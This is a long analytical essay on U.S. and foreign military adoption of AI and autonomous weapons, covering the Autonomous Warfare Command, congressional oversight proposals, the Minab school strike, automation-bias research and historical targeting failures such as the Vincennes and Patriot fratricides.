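On September 30, Hegseth announced a new command for drones and robots, to be led by a four-star general or admiral. Its stated purpose is to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will also set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

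Hegseth named the effort to create the Autonomous Warfare Command Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army beat the French. He credited the victory to a new technology, the longbow, and compared it to cheap drones that can defeat expensive older weapons. The comparison is poor because English archers had already used the longbow against the French at Crécy nearly seventy years earlier. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, also points out that France won the war.

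The November 30 memo is more modest than Hegseth's speech. The command is supposed to build affordable unmanned forces in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange," which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Nitze applied a similar test to missile shields. Unlike a belief in revolutionary technology, this test can be checked against prices.

The project's leaders plan to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command operating by October 1. Congress would normally have to authorize a new command of this kind, but the memo says that without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

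So far this moves authority over training, purchasing and careers from the services to a central headquarters, without giving any decisions to machines. But the command will have a stake in the success of autonomous weapons, much as the early Air Force did in the atomic bomb, and may judge the weapons' faults less strictly than an outsider would.

### The case against waiting

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay also kills people. An army without drones, or without defenses against them, loses soldiers to an enemy that has both. When Hegseth issued an order in October to speed up counter-drone work, a spokesperson for the task force responsible said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ..." (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

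Some in Congress share the administration's complaint. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for its "lagging pace" in buying new technology and for being slow to apply lessons from recent wars. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months, and that Congress has to consider what adversaries will bring to the battlefield. The history of GPS also supports their view.

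Whether "speed wins" is good advice depends on the system. Suppose a new drone defense would save 10 soldiers a month, and another month of testing has a 5 percent chance of finding a fault that would kill 100 people. Testing would save 5 lives on average, but 10 soldiers would die during the delay, so the army should field the system now. If the fault could kill 1,000 people, testing would save 50 lives on average, and the army should wait.

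The argument is also stronger for buying weapons than for removing people from decisions. The Senate committee complained about procurement, training and doctrine. An army could buy a drone in three months instead of three years and still have a person choose each target. Supporters need another reason to remove that person, such as jamming or an attack too fast for anyone to respond to.

### Limits proposed in Congress

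In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put new rules on AI into its draft of the annual defense policy bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of how it selected targets.
- The existing reviews of autonomous weapons would become law.
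- The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- AI could not make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The third rule may matter most, because a requirement that is in a statute would be beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and proposed its own robotics command more than three months before Hegseth announced his, so the bill is not hostile to autonomous weapons. The bill's language closely follows that of a Democratic bill, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft.

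NOTUS objects that the draft never explains what appropriate human judgment would look like. This seems right, despite the long list of requirements. The rules describe what equipment must allow a person to do, but not how much time or information the person should have before approving an attack.

Enforcement is another weakness. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the weapons work against an enemy who adapts to them, but the administration has asked Congress to cut its budget by two-thirds.

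The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the bill in early June (Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026)). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later described the legislation as "almost done" (POGO (2026)). The Senate committee's limits remain proposals until Congress passes a final text and the president signs it.

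### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remote-controlled aircraft. A pilot watches video from the drone and steers it by radio. Near the front, jamming often cuts the connection just before the drone reaches its target, and flying low behind hills or buildings can also cut it.

Both armies have responded with automatic terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour takes about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 meters, so the software may be in control for less than half a minute.

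The pilot still chooses the target but can lose the ability to change that decision. Once the link has gone, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the vehicle in those 18 seconds or the software starts following a different vehicle. A rule like the Senate committee's, which would require operators to be able to step in, is hard to apply to a drone designed to continue its attack without them.

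Some drones take over more of the decision. Tan cites Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 with drones smuggled in by truck. Ukrainian officials said some of the drones had continued by themselves along planned routes after losing their signal. That month Ukrainian military intelligence also reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets. Investigators can learn from captured electronics what a drone was able to do, but it is harder to establish how often the Russians let it choose targets.

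Armies have an alternative to automation when radio links fail. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which nobody can jam, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight and can snag or break. Armies use automatic guidance where those drawbacks matter, and they can judge the results within days. This practical reason for delegation does not depend on believing that drones will win the war.

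### China and the UN talks

Chinese strategists expect AI to bring what they call "intelligentized" war, and China's 2019 defense white paper described war as moving in that direction. Like Hegseth, they favor military AI because they expect it to speed up decisions and fear falling behind a rival. China publicly promises to keep its weapons under human control. At the UN, it has called for a ban on a very narrow class of autonomous weapons that few armies would want, since the ban would cover only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started.

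The Chinese armed forces publish little about which decisions their units leave to software, so their ambitions are better documented than their practice. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army, which may also make it wary of machines that act without orders. Trump's memorandum asserts that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," but gives no examples. Sputnik published its account of the American targeting doctrine in Chinese, so readers in China could learn that the United States might adopt fully autonomous systems because of its rivals' progress. That would give their own government the same excuse for adopting them.

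An international agreement could make such fears less persuasive, but governments do not yet share a standard. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," Britain "appropriate human oversight," and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care." Under each standard, the military decides what is appropriate.

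In September 2025, 42 states told the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft text. At the talks of November 2026, governments instead gave the group two more years to keep drafting. The Autonomous Warfare Command should have been operating for about a year by late 2028, when the experts are due to finish.

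## Human judgment when machines recommend targets

Less than two weeks into the American air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praised AI tools for helping his officers decide faster than the enemy could react. In remarks that Democracy Now! later broadcast, he added that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot." Under that promise, a machine could not fire without human approval, but an officer could still approve whatever targets it recommended.

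### The pace of Operation Epic Fury

The campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026, alongside Israeli attacks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an opening pace more than twice that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Senior officials said the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

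Dividing the time by the number of targets or strikes gives an average:

24 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = about 86 seconds per target

38 × 24 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 13,000 strikes = about 253 seconds per strike

These averages show how often American forces struck, but not how long anyone spent on a target. Many people can review different targets at the same time, and they can start long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Central Command has compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, under the scrutiny of military lawyers. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The time available therefore depends on the size of the staff:

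minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each one works ÷ targets

If 100 reviewers had each worked 12 hours on the first day's list, they could have spent 72 minutes on each target. Ten reviewers would have had about seven minutes. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven had more than 50,000 users. That figure doesn't show how many people reviewed targets, because it includes everyone from front-line troops to the president.

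An average also hides the difference between a naval base, which analysts can study for years, and a truck-mounted missile launcher, which may drive away in ten minutes. The official claims about speed are no more precise. Stanley said the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds," but later in the same statement he said it had cut the time to synchronize targeting in the region from weeks to hours. He may have been describing different steps, but neither figure measures review time.

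Stanley told Congress that AI-enabled warfare had been shown to work and that the question now was how to spread it to three million users. His evidence was mostly counts of targets, users and data requests. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November.

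The US military made a similar mistake in Vietnam, where it measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated their counts to please their superiors, and a later survey found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the measure effective (Gallitelli, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*). Software that produces targets faster makes this kind of error easier, because it raises the number that officials already want to report.

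### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 deaths, including 123 children. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156, and Iranian state media reported higher numbers. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

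The school building had once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence was put up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. On March 11 the newspaper reported that a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had reportedly set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

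The government has not admitted this. President Trump said Iran was probably to blame. Cooper told Congress in May that the attack "correlated with a US strike," but he described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base and would not accept responsibility. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that investigators gave Central Command their findings in April and that the failures went back years. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately. The Pentagon still had not released the findings by November 26, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

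Their accounts overlap without matching exactly:

- CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).
- The Los Angeles Times reported that colleagues had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site, and that the military's systems did not share data (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).
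- Bloomberg's sources listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI (Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*).

The evidence about AI's part is weaker than the evidence about the old record:

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maven helped select and rank targets in the campaign | Officials have said so publicly |
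| An outdated record led to the strike on the school | Officials have told several news organizations so anonymously |
| Heavy reliance on AI contributed | Bloomberg's sources attribute this to the unreleased inquiry |
| Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target | Critics allege it, but no published finding confirms it |

The AI Incident Database also lists the role of Maven and Claude as alleged. Reports differ on what Claude does inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize the first day's targets, while Albergotti describes it as a tool that scans and summarizes documents.

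Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought AI might have prevented the strike. An internet search would have found the school's website and a business listing, and satellite images showed playground markings. His article appeared six months before Bloomberg's, but the two accounts are compatible. People could have failed to correct the record, and software could then have carried their mistake into a strike plan more quickly.

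If CNN's sources are right, the staff ignored warnings built into their own software, so they did not simply defer to a machine. The 86-second average is also a poor explanation for Minab, because the record had been wrong for about a decade and another hour spent reviewing it would not have revealed the school.

On September 16, witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports the warning because human approval did not prevent it, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure to blame on AI. In some cases, even an inquiry may be unable to determine this. When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether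 AI had played a part (Tech Policy Press, *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*).

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Naval and air-defense crews have worked with computers that identify targets for decades, and official inquiries into their worst mistakes are public.

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show that the plane climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code. But one operator reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground, and others called out that the plane was descending toward the ship. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers, who believed the plane was an Iranian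 F-14 fighter, had less than four minutes to decide. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the mistake to stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" by men who expected an attack. But the equipment made the error easier, because the large displays did not show altitude. To see whether a plane was climbing, an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen. A nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, had also tracked the airliner, and its captain had judged it was not a threat.

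Fifteen years later, during the Iraq War, Patriot missile batteries made the opposite kind of mistake. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. Its crew had about a minute to act, thought they were the target and fired, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004), in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, found that the criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad and that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the surrounding airspace. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

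On April 2, Patriot equipment showed a ballistic missile where an American F/A-18 was flying. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because they were in automatic mode, the software then launched missiles without a separate human order to shoot, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that crews used largely automatic procedures suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq they faced only nine ballistic missile engagements, among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Suppose that a system correctly identifies all nine missiles but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile:

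41,000 ÷ 10,000 = about 4 false alarms

4 ÷ (4 + 9) = about 31 percent of alarms

Even if a system correctly identifies 99.99 percent of friendly aircraft, almost a third of its alarms would still be false. A crew that knows only the system's overall accuracy would trust those alarms far too much.

The Aegis system aboard the *Vincennes* had correct information that the crew misread, so a general instruction to trust the machine would have helped there. The same instruction would have made matters worse in Iraq, where the Patriot crews needed evidence against their system's wrong classification.

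### Experiments on automation bias

Inquiries examine cases that went badly, so they can't show how often people follow a machine's bad advice. Experiments can measure this by giving every participant the same task and controlling what the machine recommends.

The largest military-themed study of automation bias is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After giving an answer, many participants saw a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. The description of the adviser also varied in how much testing or training it mentioned. Participants could then change their answer, and the researchers measured how often they did.

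People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introduction to AI could increase their reliance on it before improving their judgment. Stanley reported that GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users but had trained just over 30,000 people, about 2.5 percent as many. Most users do not choose targets, but the officers who do will learn to use AI in the same institution.

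Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a harsher test with 558 people in two experiments. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed themselves, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

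The task was deliberately hard, and the participants did not know that the advice was worthless, so it was reasonable for them to consider it. Most were students or members of the public rather than trained officers. But uncertainty is common in targeting, and the experiment shows how easily an unsure person can give up a correct answer.

More recent writing on military decision support raises related problems, though without experiments of this kind. Gallitelli examined COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts battle plans, and warned in 2025 that commanders might rely too much on what can be expressed in numbers. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the fluent recommendations and precise coordinates language models produce encourage people to defer to them. They also warn that if nobody has worked out when a model fails, operators may learn to distrust it and stop using it even where it is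 right.

### Israel's Lavender system

The most detailed claims about review times in a real war come from Israel. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"*, an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants early in the war. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing an attack. According to the investigation, the only check was often whether the target was a man, because the armed groups did not use women as fighters.

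The officers said the army had approved this use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system right about 90 percent of the time. If both reported figures applied to the whole list:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people marked wrongly

37,000 × 20 seconds = about 206 hours of review

One person could have reviewed everyone on the list in about five 40-hour weeks. The check for a man's voice or name could catch some errors, but it would miss cases where the system had mistaken a male police officer or relief worker for a fighter. These totals include everyone marked, whether or not they were attacked.

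The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

The denial concerns the software and the rules for using it, while the officers were describing what they did. Both accounts could be partly true, since soldiers under pressure don't always follow their rules. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or its records. Just Security cites the reports as an example of over-reliance, because operators often treated the output as if it were a human decision. If the 20-second figure is right, those operators had delegated most of the decision to the software, even though a person still approved each attack.

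### When people do worse without the machine

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a mistake that involved no AI. In August 2009, twenty hours into a battle in Afghanistan, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in on his platoon. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded.

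Ramos thinks software that could combine sensor data and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines decide whom to kill in close combat, where a person crouching by a road could be a child at play or someone planting a bomb. His case also shows that several human reports can agree and still be wrong, perhaps because frightened people are all looking for the same enemy.

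Automation has prevented some deaths. American F-16 fighters have software that takes control and pulls up if the plane is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. But the software has a narrow task and a measurable danger to avoid, and it does not have to identify people.

Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, supports AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can. Another retired general, David Deptula, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is sensible in principle, but if officers accept every proposal, AI meant to support the kill chain effectively controls it.

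Accuracy matters too. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven at roughly 60 percent in identifying objects, against 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad conditions (Air Force Times). The software has probably improved since then, so the numbers are more useful for showing what a second opinion can do. If the errors of Maven and a human analyst were independent:

both wrong: 0.40 × 0.16 = about 6 percent

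exactly one wrong: (0.40 × 0.84) + (0.60 × 0.16) = about 43 percent

An analyst who always followed Maven would be wrong 40 percent of the time. One who worked separately from the software would expose most of its errors, but would disagree with it on at least 430 of every 1,000 objects, and somebody would have to resolve those disagreements. A military that allows analysts only enough time to approve proposals will not get the benefit of this separate check.

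### Time, independent information and authority to refuse

The time a reviewer needs to find the errors that matter varies with the target. A Patriot crew could have improved its decision by waiting a few seconds. At Minab, somebody needed to compare new satellite images with old ones, or search for the site's name. When an attack leaves no time for review, as with a missile approaching a ship, the meaningful human decision comes earlier, when a commander chooses whether to switch on automatic fire and under what limits.

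The information also has to be independent of the recommendation. Asking people for their own answer first is not enough, since Holbrook's participants gave one and then abandoned it. A reviewer who disagrees with the software should re-examine the evidence, preferably evidence the software did not use. In 1983, for example, Stanislav Petrov could compare the satellite alarm with ground radar.

In response to Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A bipartisan bill introduced in July, also in response to Minab, would instead make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years, with an exemption for missile defense (Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026)). The bill is right to demand a second source, but where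 that source gets its data matters more than whether it is a person. A human analyst who consulted the same outdated database would have confirmed that the school was a military site. An AI tool that compared recent satellite images might have caught the mistake.

Authority to refuse means that a reviewer can stop a strike without having to prove that the target is civilian or being penalized for slowing the campaign. CNN's account suggests that staff could continue despite the warnings about old intelligence. The software could instead have blocked any target with an outdated record until a named officer had checked it. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the United States to publish its findings on Minab and discipline or prosecute those responsible, which would give officers a stronger reason to use the authority to refuse.

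Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward. Armed forces could also test reviewers beforehand, as airport security agencies do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A military could put known errors, such as a school listed as a barracks, into the target lists it uses for exercises. If reviewers approved nearly all of these errors, their approval in a war would be poor evidence that a person had made the decision.

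## How well the historical cases predict military use of AI

Nobody can rerun the Cold War to test the lessons of earlier wonder weapons, so those lessons are useful for understanding military use of AI only if they lead to predictions that events could contradict.

### Five predictions and their scores

The older cases suggest these predictions:

- Officials will promise more than the weapon delivers. This fails if independent tests match the promises by the promised date.
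- Rivals will match or counter the weapon sooner than its owner forecasts. This fails if the lead lasts as long as officials said it would.
- Doubters will lose influence. This fails if unfavorable reviews change budgets, schedules or designs.
- Authority will pass to subordinates or machines when time or communications run short. This fails if leaders keep a decision despite the shortage, or give it up without one.
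- Use in war will correct the estimates. This fails if official claims are no closer to independent measurements after a war than before it.

| Case | Promise overstated? | Rivals faster than forecast? | Doubters sidelined? | Authority moved? | Did war correct the estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German V-weapons | Yes | Partly: defenses stopped most V-1s | Yes, by one manager's account | No shortage, no transfer | For the Allies, not for Berlin |
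| US atomic monopoly | Yes, for the early stockpile | Yes | Little sign | No shortage, no transfer | No: Hiroshima raised hopes |
| MIRVs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No transfer | Never used |
| Nuclear launch authority from 1956 | Soviet accuracy overstated | Does not apply | Partly | Yes | Never used |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Yes | No shield to counter | Partly | Considered, then restricted by law | Never used |
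| Hypersonic missiles | Yes | Yes | No clear sign | Proposed, not adopted | Yes, for some types |
| Military AI to December 2026 | Some claims | Unclear | Some signs | Yes, for jammed drones | Too early |

The scores overstate how accurate the predictions are, because the predictions were drawn from the same cases. There is also little evidence about handing over authority, since leaders clearly gave it up in only one of the older cases, the nuclear launch instructions. With missile shields and hypersonic missiles, people said that time was short and proposed automating decisions, but the United States never automated one.

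AI is a fairer test because it is new, and the results so far are mixed. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes an experimental missile-spotting program trained on images of a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. In another test, marines got past a detection system by hiding under cardboard boxes and turning somersaults.

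Lin also lists successes. One Air Force program monitors thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which will fail. Another makes missile-warning satellites more sensitive. But Lin's sources are Amazon's cloud-computing business and the company that built the satellite software, so both examples need independent confirmation.

### Cases chosen because they disappointed

Most of the older weapons in the table are famous partly because they fell short of expectations. If officials called 40 new weapons decisive and 10 lived up to it, the true rate of disappointment would be 75 percent, but a historian who studied only the well-known failures would find a rate of 100 percent. Three weapons with better reputations show how much the choice of cases matters.

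British radar began with a request for a weapon. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, the Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to develop one in response to rumors of a German death ray. He worked on detecting aircraft instead. The resulting chain of coastal stations could detect aircraft up to 200 miles out to sea, but it could not track bombers once they had crossed the coast, and it sometimes misjudged their height and number.

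At first the information was of little use. During a trial in 1937, Air Marshal Hugh Dowding watched controllers struggle to direct fighters toward aircraft acting as enemy bombers. He could hear the aircraft passing overhead, according to Warfare History Network. Pilots were getting many reports, some contradictory. The British then built a system to combine the reports before anyone acted on them, and civilian observers tracked the bombers inland.

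Controllers also learned a simple rule called the Tizzy angle. They drew a line from the fighters to the bombers and measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course. They then sent the fighters off at the same angle to the line, so that the two paths met at the tip of an isosceles triangle. Grossman and Goldman (2026) write in *From Data to Victory* that the rule raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when controllers knew the bombers' altitude, and saved several minutes.

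Radar contradicts the prediction about overstatement, because the person who misjudged it most underestimated it. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, doubted in August 1940 that attacks on the radar stations were worth continuing. Germany had radar too, as World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System* points out, so the British advantage came largely from organization. Radar also complicates the prediction about authority. Time was short, but the radio links worked, and the decision about where to fly moved from the pilot to a controller who could see more of the battle. Time pressure can therefore centralize decisions if communications are good.

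### The 1991 Gulf War

The 1991 war against Iraq is the strongest case for American faith in technology. The GAO, which audits for Congress, concluded in *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) that the 43-day air campaign was decisive and that very few Americans died in it. But it also found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had made claims about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs that were overstated or could not be verified.

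The phrase "one target, one bomb" had become popular. In fact, each target that analysts judged destroyed had received an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. Guided munitions made up 8 percent of the tonnage and 84 percent of the cost, which gives their relative price per ton:

(84 ÷ 8) ÷ (16 ÷ 92) = about 60

A ton of guided munitions therefore cost about 60 times as much as a ton of ordinary bombs. The guided munitions could still have been worth the price, because many targets were hit with both kinds and GAO could not separate their effects. The Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine said it was hard to imagine worse military advice than GAO's report. Its article *GAO Launches a Dud* objected that the report left the impression that stealth and guided weapons did no better than older, cheaper systems. The magazine is obviously loyal to the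 Air Force, but GAO's averages cannot settle whether the newer weapons did better.

The 1991 Gulf War shows that officials can oversell a weapon that does help to win. It is also evidence against the prediction that using a weapon in war corrects estimates of what it can do. The audit appeared five years after the fighting, and the Pentagon had already cited the success of advanced weapons in a 1993 review of what to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the war as the standard demonstration that precise, connected weapons could replace a larger number of older ones, an idea that later reshaped Western armed forces. A fuller version of the audit, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), warned that the lessons were limited because the conditions had been unusual. War seems to correct an estimate quickly when a weapon fails in public, as the Kinzhal did, but people have less reason to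 ask which weapons contributed to a victory when their owner wins.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Small drones have had a larger effect than many weapons that cost far more, but analysts disagree about how to describe that effect. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield gradually and had given neither Russia nor Ukraine a decisive advantage. People still piloted most of the drones, few were connected to a wider network, and each army quickly copied and countered the other's. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have changed the character of war through their numbers.

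Davis draws on Lanchester's laws, formulas from the First World War. For forces that can aim at one another, the square law is:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each weapon × number of weapons²

Suppose a cheap drone is a quarter as effective as an expensive one and costs a tenth as much. An army can buy ten times as many for the same money, and under Lanchester's square law their fighting strength is 0.25 × 10², or 25 times as great. The law holds only if every weapon can reach the enemy and the enemy does not change its tactics. Jamming and dispersal break both conditions, so the real advantage is much smaller.

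Both descriptions can be right, because a weapon can change how everyone fights without deciding who wins. Automatic guidance has spread since the CNAS study came out nearly three years ago. But in August, War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, still denied that small drones had revolutionized war and cautioned the Pentagon against AI hype. Drones fit the prediction that rivals catch up quickly.

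### What a fair sample would need

A list of failures with three successes added is still unrepresentative. It is better to start with forecasts made before the outcome was known. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of land warfare in 2020. Their sources included a news magazine, an Army study and a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored each forecast between 0 and 1.

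The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensors, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare scored 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. This record is much better than the wonder weapons' and suggests that forecasts about information technology, including AI, may deserve more trust than forecasts about lasers.

However, a forecast counted as correct if anyone in the world had tested a finished system, was selling one or was using one experimentally. A forecast of the V-2 would have met that standard in 1944, because Kott and Perconti measured whether a technology would exist, not whether it would win battles. They also did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, and they finished scoring two years before 2020. An earlier study they cite found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead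 came true, but it counted a forecast as true only if the event happened close to the predicted date.

A fair sample would begin with every weapons program under way in some past year, including those officials ignored. For each, researchers would compare the promised cost, effect and date with the results. To learn about delegation, they would also need to record who could use the weapon before and after it entered service, and how much time and communication those people had. They could then compare leaders who believed in a weapon with leaders who faced the same pressure but doubted it.

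### Other explanations of who adopts new weapons

Several scholars explain military change with little reference to belief. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, centered his theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) on "adoption capacity," an armed force's ability to put new technology and tactics into practice. In this theory, an innovation spreads quickly if it is cheap and fits the existing organization, but slowly if it is expensive or requires officers to give up the branches and careers they know, however enthusiastic their leaders are. Adoption capacity came up again in an interview about Pentagon AI in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*.

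Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that institutions limit what armed forces can automate. In his view, AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the data and human judgment that predictions require. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), Lindsay points out that businesses can rely on contracts, courts and a stable currency, while armies must contend with deception and violence. AI that performs well in commerce may therefore disappoint in war. He told Georgia Tech that the hard problems in AI "really are judgment and data problems." He expects that as military organizations automate, they will become more complex and people will become more important.

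Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces matters more than which weapons they have. Troops who disperse, take cover and combine infantry, armor and artillery can survive against very lethal weapons, while badly handled troops lose even with good equipment. In *Back In the Trenches* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), he applied this to Ukraine and found that although some of the tools were new, most of the results resembled those of earlier wars because both armies adapted. *The drone revolution?* summarizes such skeptics' broader view that technology can multiply the strength of a skilled force but cannot determine who wins.

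Suppose an army gives two brigades the same targeting software. If the wonder-weapon account is right, the brigade that is more enthusiastic about the software will check its proposals less. Horowitz would expect the brigade that has to reorganize least to adopt the software first. Lindsay would expect both brigades to need more people to maintain the data and settle disagreements, and Biddle would expect the better-trained brigade to gain more from the software.

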